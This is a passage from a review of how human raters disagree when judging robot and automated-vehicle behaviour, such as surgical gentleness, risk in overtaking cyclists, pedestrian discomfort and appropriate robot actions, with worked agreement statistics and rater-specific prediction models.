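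The wording of the item also varies. *Enabling single-site laparoscopy* used a version that gave the lowest score to surgeons who often used unnecessary force or caused damage. *Robotic hepaticojejunostomy training in novices using robotic simulation and dry-lab suturing (ROSIM)* defined its "gentleness" item as gentle handling that does not result in injury. A trainee who keeps pulling too hard without injuring anything could get the lowest score under the first wording and a good one under the second. A force readout would not remove this difference, and could even increase it by revealing unnecessary force that raters using the first wording had overlooked.

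For robotic surgery, many assessors use the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS), which has an item called "force sensitivity". Agreement on the total score is often low. Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery*, had seven experienced surgeons score each video of an operation on a pig. The intraclass correlation for the average of the seven scores was between 0.60 and 0.71 in three batches of videos. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement. For a single rater, the standard conversion gives:

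0.60 / (7 − 6 × 0.60) = 0.18 and 0.71 / (7 − 6 × 0.71) = 0.26

The trainees had all just finished the same one-week course. If they performed similarly, the raters had few real differences to agree on, which would lower these figures. The totals also cannot show how well the raters agreed on force sensitivity alone.

Raters disagree partly because some are stricter than others. *Simulation-based assessment of robotic cardiac surgery skills* used a modified version of GEARS and split the variation in scores by source. Differences in strictness accounted for 21% to 34% of the variation, depending on the task. In one task, dissecting an artery in the chest, they accounted for 33%, while differences between the people being scored accounted for only 4%.

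### What experts reward when someone measures the force

Straižys and colleagues come closest to showing what raters would do with force data. Twelve medical students used the sensor-equipped scalpel to make oval cuts in artificial skin, and three of them repeated the task two months later. Four surgeons watched videos of the 15 sessions and sorted them by proficiency, using their own criteria. They all placed the same two sessions last but disagreed about many of the others. One student received the top score from one surgeon and the second-lowest from two others. The intraclass correlation was 0.45.

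The researchers then compared each expert's scores with the measured forces. Experts B and C preferred strong, steady cuts with few interruptions. Expert A gave high scores to students who often stopped to stretch the skin again, and mentioned this in written comments. These stops made the force rise and fall. Expert D preferred a consistent force but did not seem to care how large it was.

If these patterns are real, showing the experts the force readings could have made each of them more certain without bringing them closer to agreement. Expert A would see the rise and fall as good technique, and expert B would see it as hesitation. But with only 15 sessions and many possible features of the force, some apparent preferences may be coincidences, and the experts were judging proficiency, which is not the same as gentleness.

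Whether low force indicates skill depends on the task. In *Force-based assessment of tissue handling skills in simulation training for robot-assisted surgery*, experts used less force than novices in almost all trials. A rater who had seen this pattern might take low force as a sign of skill, but experts B and C gave higher scores to students who cut with more force on average. A cut needs enough force to go through the skin cleanly, so a very light cut may be a bad one.

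### The same touch for a different reason

*Hey, robot!* also reviews work by Chen and colleagues, who found that people responded better to a nursing robot's touch when it was meant to clean their skin than when it was meant to comfort them. In their experiment, 56 participants lay on a hospital bed while a robot wiped their forearm with a towel. The robot made the same movements for everyone and applied an average force of 2.4 newtons, which varied little between participants. The robot told half of them that it was cleaning them and the other half that everything would be all right.

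One of the 28 people in the cleaning group agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with ten of 28 in the comfort group. A rater who had all the force readings but did not know what the robot had said would have missed the cause of this difference.

But knowing the purpose did not make everyone respond alike. People in the comfort group all felt nearly the same force and heard the same words, yet some wished the robot had left them alone and others did not. They may have had different standards for when a robot should touch someone. Participants were asked whether they wanted the touch, and a person can find a touch gentle and still not want it. Six participants said the robot was lighter or gentler than they had expected, so their answers to a question about gentleness might also have depended on their expectations.

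The experiment also shows that alarm can come from something other than force. Participants the robot warned before touching them felt more aroused than those it spoke to afterwards, and some said its voice had startled them. A rater who thinks "gentle" means "not alarming" might mark the robot down for speaking too loudly.

No published robot study appears to have shown raters the contact forces and measured whether they then agreed more about gentleness. A direct test would have raters judge the same touches with and without force readings, and with and without a written definition of "gentle".

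### Why a pain limit does not define gentleness

Safety standards set numerical limits on contact. ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, it treats any unintended contact as a hazard and requires that such contact not exceed the onset of pain or cause even a slight injury. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the specification's material on collaborative robots.

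Some of the limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, which DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises. DGUV is the German Social Accident Insurance. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, in three rounds of measurement. A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the skin and increased the force steadily. The pain threshold was the lowest intensity that the person felt as painful. These are the force thresholds at two of the places:

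| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
| Pad of the index finger | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |

A force of 20 newtons on the chewing muscle would hurt more than half of the people tested, but not the least sensitive tenth. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher pain thresholds, while age made little difference. The researchers warn against applying the results to people who are ill, such as the patients a nursing robot would touch.

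The pressure limits from the Mainz study cover only cases in which a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. Later tests, reported in DGUV (2019), covered both clamping and impact, again by slowly increasing the load until volunteers felt slight pain. The DGUV summary describes the existing limits in ISO/TS 15066 as preliminary and based on a literature survey. This probably refers to limits that did not come from the Mainz study.

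Better limits would still not define gentleness. No one reported pain from the nursing robot's touch, but some people did not want it. A robot that keeps nudging a patient's shoulder can be rough without hurting. Peeling a dressing off a wound may hurt however carefully the robot moves, but the patient would still want it to be gentle, and it can be.

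## Do people who see the same traffic scene accept the same risk?

When an automated car passes a cyclist without touching him, there is no contact force to measure, so raters have to judge the risk of a collision that did not happen. They can disagree about how likely a collision was (the estimated risk) and about how likely a collision can be before the pass becomes unacceptable (the tolerated risk).

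### Same odds, different verdicts

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It could wait ten seconds for a wider stretch, but it overtakes at once and leaves a gap of one metre. Anna and Ben study a complete recording. They agree that the chance of contact was 1 in 10,000, but Anna calls the manoeuvre acceptable and Ben doesn't.

They may be weighing the possible contact against the wait. On this view, overtaking is acceptable if:

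chance of contact × badness of contact < badness of waiting

The highest chance of contact a rater will tolerate is how bad they think waiting is, divided by how bad they think contact is. If Anna thinks contact is 5,000 times as bad as a ten-second wait and Ben thinks it is 50,000 times as bad, her limit is 1 in 5,000 and his is 1 in 50,000. They both believe the same estimate of the chance of contact, but it lies between their limits, so Anna tolerates the risk and Ben doesn't. A new estimate would make them agree about the risk only if it were above 1 in 5,000 or below 1 in 50,000.

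Ben may believe that a car should never put a cyclist at avoidable risk to save its passenger time, however small the risk or long the delay. Or he may be judging a policy of overtaking like this, while Anna is judging a single pass. A fleet that overtakes like this 10,000 times a day would hit about one cyclist a day. If Anna and Ben are judging different things, the question was underspecified, and they might agree once someone tells them which to judge.

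Now suppose that both would tolerate a chance of 1 in 10,000, but they estimate the chance differently.

| | Anna's estimate | Anna's limit | Ben's estimate | Ben's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different limits | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Different estimates | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In both rows Anna answers "acceptable" and Ben "not acceptable", so the training data would be identical. Raters can also give the same answer despite differing in how much danger they see and how much they tolerate, because the one who sees more danger may also tolerate more.

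### Why a complete recording doesn't settle the odds

The chance of contact depends on how often a cyclist in this position would swerve, which a recording of a single pass can't show. Anna may picture an experienced rider on a dry road, while Ben may picture someone who steers around a drain without looking back, so they estimate different risks.

Records of other overtakes would help, but it takes many of them to show that the chance of contact is small. If the true chance of contact is p, the chance of seeing no contact in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 passes without contact, the true chance could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. Supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without contact. Someone also has to decide which passes are similar enough to count. If Ben includes wet roads and Anna doesn't, they will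 get different rates from the same archive.

Raters may also mean different things by the risk of a manoeuvre. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 2,164 people to rate the most dangerous moment in short motorway clips, collecting 141,628 ratings. They then used a model based partly on continuous ratings from a driving simulator to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each clip. Clips with similar peaks could differ in how much risk built up overall. A car that brakes hard once and a car that follows too closely for several seconds might therefore get the same score. Without the instruction to rate the most dangerous moment, some raters might have scored the peak and others the whole clip.

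### Which car drove more reasonably?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, an early study of agreement about driving, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) simulated 92 traffic scenes and made several versions of each, with the car taking a different path in each version. Most of the team worked at Motional, which develops automated cars. Sixty-five annotators watched pairs of versions and chose the one with more reasonable driving. All the annotators had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. They made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

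| Annotators who chose the more popular version | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

If a share m of annotators choose one version, two annotators picked at random will agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². This is 82% for a 90–10 split but only 52% for a 60–40 split, barely better than guessing. Across all pairs, two annotators would agree between two-thirds and four-fifths of the time. Raters of the Walker robot agreed more often, even about humanness, but their agreement figure leaves out "equal" answers. Helou and colleagues allowed no ties and deliberately included difficult comparisons.

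Some of the votes concern how much room a car should leave. In one pair of videos, a car either changed lanes to keep away from a pedestrian beside the road or stayed in its lane and passed closer. All 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane, although it passed too close under a rule written by experts. In another pair, 33 of 34 preferred a slow car that came close to a pedestrian on the road over a much faster one that broke the experts' distance rule by less. These annotators agreed with each other against the experts, but a choice between two videos can't show whether they tolerated more risk than the experts did or thought there was hardly any risk.

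Other votes probably reflect missing evidence. 29 of 34 annotators chose the version of the car that hit another vehicle over the version that hit a pedestrian. The animations didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, so the other five may have cared just as much about the pedestrian.

*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ranks possible paths for a car on a simplified map seen from above. In the study, 21 people saw the same maps and chose between two paths in each of seven scenes. They chose the path the program ranked higher in 124 of 146 votes, or 84.9%. That figure measures agreement with the program, but the votes also show how often two participants would agree with each other.

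| The program's preferred path | Votes for and against | Chance that two participants agree |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids a car | 21–0 | 100% |
| Stays off a walkway | 21–0 | 100% |
| Avoids a pedestrian | 20–1 | 90% |
| Is the shorter of two safe routes | 19–2 | 82% |
| Reaches the target | 15–6 | 57% |
| Ends nearer the target | 15–6 | 57% |
| Avoids a cyclist | 13–7 | 52% |

The average of the last column is 77%, which is lower than the agreement with the program. Pohl and colleagues doubt that seven people knowingly chose to hit a cyclist. They suspect that the cyclist was hard to see on the map, since nearly everyone avoided the pedestrian. Giving people the same simplified information as the program made the comparison fair, but the maps left out speed limits and traffic signals, and the other road users did not move.

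We can also learn little from the survey about how much risk people accept. The unsafe paths led to a collision or onto a walkway, so participants never had to weigh a small chance of harm. They also never had to choose between safety and reaching the target, so a program that put the target first and safety second would have matched the same 124 votes.

### Listing every acceptable action

In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked people directly which manoeuvres they found acceptable, which the comparisons above did not show. They used an image-editing model to add unusual objects, such as a dog, a fallen tree or an oil spill, to pictures taken from a car. Three annotators independently listed every acceptable action for each of 1,768 images. An action combined one of five choices of speed, such as slowing down or stopping, with one of five choices of position, such as keeping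 to the lane or moving slightly left.

All three raters gave identical lists for 78.51% of the images. This is a strict test. Suppose there is a pothole ahead, and Anna accepts either slowing down in the lane or slowing down while moving left, but Ben accepts only the second action. They count as disagreeing, although the second action would satisfy both.

Tang and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can give partial credit for similar lists. To calculate this credit, they take the share of all listed actions that appear on both lists and multiply it by 2/3 if one list contains the other, or by 1/3 if the lists only overlap. Anna and Ben share one of two actions, and Anna's list contains Ben's, so they get 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.

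| Type of object | Examples | Identical lists | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Shadow, plastic bag | 83.7% | 0.771 |
| Full blockage | Fallen tree, flooded road | 83.5% | 0.783 |
| Nonliving object | Traffic cone, shopping cart | 81.3% | 0.815 |
| Living being | Dog, cyclist | 79.3% | 0.817 |
| Road hazard | Pothole, oil spill | 64.4% | 0.692 |
| All images | | 78.5% | 0.825 |

Road hazards appeared in about a fifth of the images but caused 124 of the 380 disagreements. Tang and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity, because an annotator could defend driving on carefully in the lane, steering around the hazard or stopping, although a fallen tree leaves fewer options.

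Missing evidence may also have contributed to the disagreement. The annotators had one forward-facing image, the car's recent motion and its navigation instruction. They could not see how deep a pothole was or whether another car was close behind, and both matter when deciding whether to stop. But two people who knew both facts might still disagree about which risk to accept. Driving through the pothole will probably damage a tyre, while steering around it carries a much smaller chance of hitting an oncoming car, which would be much worse.

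The annotators then discussed the 380 disputed images. They considered each action separately, based on the object's position, the space on the road and the surrounding traffic, rather than automatically keeping every action anyone had listed or only those everyone had listed. They removed swerves in an unsafe direction and sometimes added a more cautious alternative.

This produced one agreed list per image, but annotators can reach agreement in different ways. Anna may drop "keep to the lane" because Ben points out that the pothole is directly in front of a wheel, which corrects her estimate of the risk. Or she may drop it because Ben is more cautious and she doesn't want to argue, so his tolerance for risk replaces hers. The final list would be the same in both cases. The initial 78.51% may also overstate how much the annotators agreed independently, because they followed a shared guide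 and a template suggested possible actions before the human review.

### How much distance is enough?

The gap to the vehicle ahead is easy to measure, but people who know it exactly can still disagree about whether it is large. Drivers usually express the gap as the time they would take to cover it, so a 2-second gap at 25 metres per second is 50 metres.

Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) labelled one-minute recordings of everyday driving by percentile in *DriveDNA*. A recording counted as "large headway" if its typical time gap to the vehicle ahead was in the top fifth for that kind of driving. An auditor watched 240 recordings alongside the measurements and judged whether the labels for eight kinds of behaviour fitted. Of the 30 recordings checked for large headway, the auditor accepted 21 labels, rejected four and was unsure about five. Leaving out the unsure answers, the acceptance rate for large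 headway was 84.0%, the lowest of the eight, compared with 93.0% for all labels. Wang and colleagues call large headway the most subjective of the judgements.

Only one person compared the labels with the recordings, so this audit does not measure agreement between raters. A second person might have accepted all 30 or rejected ten. The sample is also too small to show that large headway is harder to judge than the other behaviours. Still, the auditor accepted 28 of 30 labels for "close following", which the researchers defined using the opposite end of the same time-gap scale. It may be easier to recognise that a gap is too short than to decide when one has become large.

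Drivers' own choices give a better idea of how much people differ. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive on a simulated motorway. They fitted a model to the periods when participants followed another vehicle closely. The gap a driver settled at ranged from 1.0 second at the 10th percentile to 2.4 seconds at the 90th. At the typical speed of 26 metres per second, these gaps are 26 and 63 metres.

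A driver who leaves a short gap may tolerate more risk, but may instead be confident that the vehicle ahead won't brake, or may be misjudging the distance, which people often underestimate in virtual reality headsets like the one in this study. *Wait or cross?* (2026) comes closer to separating the two kinds of disagreement because it measured both how risky pedestrians thought it was to cross in front of automated trucks and how long a gap they accepted. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds, and both measures varied substantially between people. Researchers can use them together to distinguish a pedestrian who thinks a short gap is safe from one who considers it dangerous and crosses anyway.

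The same driver's limit also varies. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, stable differences between people explained 52% to 61% of the variation in the main driving measures, such as the average gap over a whole drive. But when they estimated the preferred gap separately for each period of close following, only 16% of the remaining variation was between drivers, while 29% was between different drives by the same person and 55% was between periods within a single drive. Some of this variation is measurement error, because the shortest periods lasted only 15 seconds. The rest suggests that the same driver accepts a gap at one moment that they would not choose a few minutes later.

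## Whose view of the robot should count?

A cyclist may judge a close pass by an automated car differently from someone watching an overhead recording of it. If the onlooker could see the pass from the bicycle, the two might agree. But seeing another view can also show raters that the robot affects two people differently, and they then have to decide whose experience to score.

### The same path from three viewpoints

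In *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), 24 people watched a simulated robot in virtual reality. Two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other, and the robot drove through them, passing 0.95 metres from the nearest pedestrian and 2.53 metres from the farthest. Participants saw the scene from overhead and from the positions of the nearest and farthest pedestrians.

From each viewpoint, participants saw three versions of the robot. The first followed a path from a conventional planning program. The second followed a path that a program had learned in simulation, and changed lanes earlier than the first. The third took the learned path, but slowed down and nodded at the participant. After each of the nine trials, participants rated the robot's sociability (warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly) and disturbance (scary, creepy, uncanny and weird) on seven-point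 scales. The table gives the mean ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Viewpoint | Robot | Sociability | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Conventional | 3.90 (1.17) | 2.39 (1.14) |
| Overhead | Learned | 3.99 (1.26) | 2.31 (1.25) |
| Overhead | Learned, with nod | 3.99 (1.36) | 2.07 (1.11) |
| Farthest pedestrian | Conventional | 3.96 (1.42) | 2.29 (1.21) |
| Farthest pedestrian | Learned | 4.00 (1.45) | 1.92 (0.82) |
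| Farthest pedestrian | Learned, with nod | 4.71 (1.57) | 2.47 (1.65) |
| Nearest pedestrian | Conventional | 3.15 (1.22) | 2.80 (1.36) |
| Nearest pedestrian | Learned | 3.50 (1.33) | 2.51 (1.35) |
| Nearest pedestrian | Learned, with nod | 4.48 (1.59) | 2.91 (1.68) |

Across the three robots, disturbance averaged 2.7 from the nearest pedestrian's position, 2.3 from overhead and 2.2 from the farthest pedestrian's position. The nearest view was significantly more disturbing than the overhead view (p = 0.036) and the farthest view (p = 0.008), but the overhead and farthest views did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). Each p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if viewpoint had no effect.

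Sociability averaged 3.7 from the nearest view, 4.0 from overhead and 4.2 from the farthest view. Only the difference between the nearest and farthest views was significant (p = 0.0006, versus p = 0.21 for each of the other two comparisons).

These differences in average ratings don't measure agreement between raters. If everyone had raised their disturbance score by the same amount when they moved to the nearest position, they would have disagreed as much as before. The standard deviations, which give a rough idea of how much participants differed, were larger from the nearest position than from overhead for all three robots and both qualities. With 24 people this could be chance, and overhead disturbance scores had less room to vary because they were closer to the bottom of the scale. Still, there is no sign that a pedestrian's view made participants agree more.

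Some of the spread in ratings came from attitudes participants already had. Those who reported more anxiety about interacting with robots in a questionnaire before the trials gave lower sociability ratings. This anxiety explained 39% of the variation between participants in sociability ratings, but less than 1% of the variation in disturbance ratings.

### Disturbing to whom?

Missing evidence could explain why raters found the robot more disturbing from the nearest position than from overhead. Someone looking down can see the gap between the robot and the pedestrian but may not realise how close the robot feels. Suppose Anna watches from overhead and Ben from the nearest position, and Ben finds the robot more disturbing. If Anna then watches from Ben's position and gives the same score as he did, she lacked evidence when she watched from overhead.

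This explanation fits the difference between the two pedestrians less well. The farthest pedestrian also sees the robot at eye level, and a low disturbance score from that position correctly describes how the robot affects someone 2.53 metres away. A rater who has tried every position has seen both effects, but still can't give the robot one disturbance score without deciding whose disturbance to count. If the question doesn't specify this, the criterion is underspecified. To tell whether raters disagree for this reason or because they lack evidence, an experimenter would have to vary the view and the wording of the question independently.

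The effect of the nod also depended on the viewpoint. It raised the learned robot's sociability rating from 3.50 to 4.48 (p = 0.023) from the nearest position and from 4.00 to 4.71 (p = 0.047) from the farthest, but made no difference from overhead. Agrawal and colleagues did not correct these p-values for the number of tests, so the second result is weak. In each pedestrian's view, the robot nodded at the participant. In a real corridor it might nod at one pedestrian and ignore the other five, so the two improvements might not occur together.

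### Video, virtual reality and real robots

A person's preferences can also change with the display. De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, asked 31 people to compare the same 25 pairs of robot paths in a virtual reality headset, an overhead video and a first-person video. People made the same choice in any two of these displays only 67% to 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

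The researchers conclude that preferences change with the display, but they never repeated a pair in the same display, so much of the difference may come from participants choosing inconsistently. If each participant made a random error on 19% of choices, only 69% of choices (0.81² + 0.19²) would match across two displays, even if the display had no effect. Participants could not replay a pair or call it a tie, which makes errors more likely. Viewpoint alone also can't explain the changes, because the headset and the first-person video showed the robot from the same position, yet switching between them changed about as many choices as switching to the overhead video.

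When people chose differently in the headset and the videos, they tended to prefer shorter, more direct paths in the videos, and these sometimes took the robot closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test whether this tendency was significant, but they trained a robot on the choices from each display and found a similar pattern. The robot trained on headset choices kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on choices from the overhead videos. A robot trained without human preferences kept 1.25 metres away, so training on the video choices may have brought the robot closer to people.

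Seeing a robot in person does not always change how people rate it. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, showed 119 people a conversation between an actor and a child-sized robot, either live, in a headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The live audience felt more present in the scene than people watching either screen, but the four groups did not differ significantly in how eerie or likeable they found the robot. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, likewise found no difference in trust or engagement when people met a museum robot in reality, in virtual reality or on a screen.

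Mara and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have missed small differences. Their participants were bystanders, and the robot never came towards them. Evidence about close encounters is mixed. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites research that found strong general agreement between people's responses to being approached by a real robot and by one on video. But *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes an experiment in which people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one. If the same is true in a corridor, a headset may exaggerate how disturbing a close pass is. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a real robot could instead cause stronger reactions, because people would hear it and might fear a collision.

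None of these comparisons shows whether people agree more with each other when they see a real robot. *Can a Humanoid Face be Expressive?* measures this for facial expressions rather than movement. Fifteen people named the expressions on a robot's face. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.51 for photographs, 0.64 for 3D models and 0.65 for the physical robot. The researchers consider these levels comparable, and with so few people the plausible ranges overlap widely. Even with the robot in front of them, people often disagreed about which emotion it was showing.

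### When observers and participants disagree

Observers can see someone clearly and still misjudge how they feel. *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that recorded 25 older adults in Sweden as each talked with a robot for about seven minutes. Three researchers scored the participants' enjoyment from 1 (discomfort or frustration) to 5 (immersion or a deeper connection with the robot). They could see the participant's face and a side view of the conversation, and they had already spent four hours discussing three example videos and agreeing on signs of enjoyment.

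The annotators still disagreed. For whole conversations, the intraclass correlation for a single annotator was 0.48. One annotator tended to give higher scores, and leaving that person out raised the figure to 0.58. Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret behaviour that everyone could see. When one participant laughed, an annotator gave the exchange a 5 for enjoyment, while the others took the laugh as frustration and gave it a 2 and a 3.

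After the conversation, the participants rated it themselves. The table shows how these ratings correlated with the annotators' overall scores.

| Participant's own rating | Correlation with annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the conversation | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Fun to talk to the robot | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Interesting conversation | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Did not feel strange | 0.42 | 0.04 |
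| Average of the four | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Only the correlation with strangeness was statistically significant. With 25 participants, the true correlation for the average rating could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.66, so the study gives only a rough estimate of how well observers recognise enjoyment.

One participant rated a conversation with the robot highly in every respect, although the annotators gave it a low score. The participant talked about having seen UFOs, and the robot kept asking for explanations. The participant asked twice to change the subject, fidgeted and turned to the experimenters for help. Irfan and colleagues suggest that this person may have wanted to please the researchers or avoid their judgement, or may simply have enjoyed the novelty of talking to a robot.

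The other participant used the robot mainly for practical requests and ran into many failures. The participant laughed these off and carried on, so the annotators saw more enjoyment than the participant later reported. Participants may also have judged the robot against their expectations, which the annotators could not see.

In the first case, the participant's own report may have been less accurate than the annotators' scores. In the second, the annotators probably lacked evidence about the participant's feelings, which no camera can record directly. The gap between the scores does not show which side was wrong.

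Researchers can also ask observers to predict a participant's rating instead of giving their own opinion. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) had 60 people follow a robot through a virtual warehouse and rate how competent, surprising and clear in its intentions it was. Human observers then tried to predict these ratings from recorded data, but machine-learning models did better in most cases. The recordings must therefore have contained clues that the observers missed or misinterpreted. One possible reason is that the models had learned from followers' ratings, while the observers may have relied on their own idea of a good guide.

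### Should the affected person decide?

The affected person's view should arguably prevail. If the question is whether a robot disturbed a pedestrian and she sincerely says that it did, an onlooker who saw nothing wrong has no good reason to overrule her, because the onlooker can at best estimate what she knows more directly.

The case for relying on the person who encountered the robot is weaker for qualities that depend on more than her feelings. The robot in the warehouse sometimes deliberately led people away from their destination, and they had not been told in advance where they were going. A follower might have thought the robot competent until the mistake became obvious, while an observer with a map would have noticed it sooner. A pedestrian looking at her phone may be comfortable because she didn't notice a near miss. She can say how the encounter felt, but an onlooker may know more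 about how safe it was.

When a robot affects several people, their views can conflict. Suppose the robot in the study by Agrawal and colleagues could take either of two paths past the six pedestrians, and each pedestrian accurately reported how disturbing it was on the seven-point scale:

| | Nearest pedestrian | Each of the other five | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
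| Path B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Anna prefers path A because it causes less disturbance on average. Five of the six pedestrians would also vote for it. Ben prefers path B because path A puts most of the disturbance on one person to make the others slightly more comfortable. To settle their disagreement, Anna and Ben need a rule for combining the pedestrians' scores. Another camera or interview would not help, because they both already accept what every pedestrian says.

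The scores may not be comparable either. One person may give a 5 for the same feeling that another rates a 3, or the nearest pedestrian may be unusually nervous around robots. A robot that looks after one person at home should probably adapt to how nervous that person is. But if a researcher is comparing two robots in a corridor, relying on the nearest pedestrian's scores could make the result depend on who walked past.

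A rating that counts only the pedestrians in the corridor could leave out other people who matter, such as a patient waiting for the robot to deliver an emergency drug.

More precise wording can settle part of this. *Metrics vs Surveys* described each scene to its participants from the pedestrians' perspective, which doesn't establish whose perspective counts most when there are several pedestrians. Manso and colleagues asked how much a robot disturbed the people in general, which doesn't establish how to combine their reactions. An experimenter could instead ask how much the robot disturbed the pedestrian it passed most closely and check the answers against that person's own report, but this would leave out the other pedestrians. Asking about each pedestrian separately would preserve their different experiences, but a robot that has to choose one path would still need a rule for weighing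 them.

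## Do raters hold stable standards of their own?

A rule for weighing people's answers makes sense only if those answers reflect lasting opinions. If raters disagreed purely by accident, we could learn nothing about what a rater wants from their low score for a robot, and their next score could just as easily be high. Researchers can test for lasting opinions by checking whether knowing who gave a rating helps predict it.

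Suppose Anna and Ben share one standard and differ only through random slips. A model can then predict their average score from a description of the scene, and adding the rater's name won't improve its predictions. But if Ben usually gives robots lower scores when children are nearby, a model trained with raters' names can use that pattern to predict his later scores better. The two models have to be compared on ratings that neither was trained on, because a model with more adjustable numbers can fit even random slips in its training data.

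For this test, researchers only need to record who gave each rating, whereas the repeated ratings in SocNav1 and SocNav2 required people to judge the same scene twice.

### Is it appropriate to vacuum here?

*Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020) introduced MannersDB, a set of simulated living-room scenes with a robot and varying numbers of adults, children and animals. Raters scored how appropriate it would be for the robot to do things like vacuum, carry warm food or start a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The researchers collected 15 opinions per scene and checked that raters were paying attention by asking whether the scene contained a child or an animal.

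On average, raters thought it was less appropriate for the robot to vacuum or carry big objects when it was very close to people, and more appropriate for it to start a conversation when it was close to someone and facing them.

Tjomsland and colleagues took Cronbach's alphas of 0.89 for one set of actions and 0.85 for the other as a sign of good agreement. Alpha measures how consistently several scores move together, and it rises with the number of scores. The paper doesn't specify which scores went into it. If alpha was calculated across the 15 raters, the conversion used above for the surgeons' GEARS totals gives only 0.34 and 0.28 for a single rater. If it was calculated across the eight actions in each set, a few raters who scored every action high would have raised alpha even if the other raters disagreed with them.

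A later version, MannersDB+, has 1,000 scenes for each of three robots and covers nine actions. It contains 9,238 annotations from 444 people, or about three per scene and 21 per person. (*GRACE* (2024), which also uses the dataset, gives 9,238 as the number of people, apparently by mistake.)

Researchers often average these scores. *Mind the Context* (2026), for example, combines about three annotations per image into one score for each action. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 then average to 3, the same as if all three raters had found the action neither appropriate nor inappropriate.

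### A profile for each rater

In *StARS*, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) kept the raters separate. They adapted a method from recommender systems, which use a user's other ratings and other users' ratings to predict how that user will rate an item. Here, the users are raters and the items are scenes.

The model learns a short list of numbers for each rater, each scene and each action. It adds a second list to the scene's own, which a neural network calculates from a description of the scene, such as where people are. The prediction is then:

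predicted score = personal match + general suitability + rater offset + scene offset + overall constant

The model calculates the personal match by multiplying the rater's numbers, the scene's combined numbers and the action's numbers position by position, then adding up the results. General suitability combines the scene description with the action in a similar way but leaves out the rater, so it is the same for everyone. The rater offset is a single number that raises or lowers all of one person's scores.

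Suppose one position has come to represent nearby children, and a child is close to the robot. Without the personal match, the model predicts 4.0 for carrying warm food and 3.5 for starting a conversation. If Anna is relaxed about children, her match for warm food might be −0.2, while Ben's is −1.5. That lowers the predicted score for warm food to 3.8 for Anna and 2.5 for Ben. If both have a match of zero for conversation, its score stays at 3.5 for each of them. The model would therefore predict that Anna prefers the robot to carry warm food and Ben prefers it to start a conversation.

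Ozbey and colleagues added these profiles to several existing models that predict scores from the scene alone. They tested each model on a fifth of the annotations at a time, after training it on the rest. These are the results for the strongest scene-only model on each dataset:

| Dataset | Measure | Scene only | With StARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MannersDB+ | Correlation with actual scores | 0.31 | 0.57 |
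| MannersDB+ | Typical error (root mean square), in points | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| SocNav1 | Correlation with actual scores | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| SocNav1 | Mean squared error, on a 0–1 scale | 0.018 | 0.013 |

On MannersDB+, the scene explained about 10% of the variation in scores (0.31²), and the full model about 32% (0.57²). StARS improved the other four models by similar amounts. With StARS, even the simplest of them reached a correlation of 0.53, well above the best scene-only model. The improvements were statistically significant for every model on both datasets.

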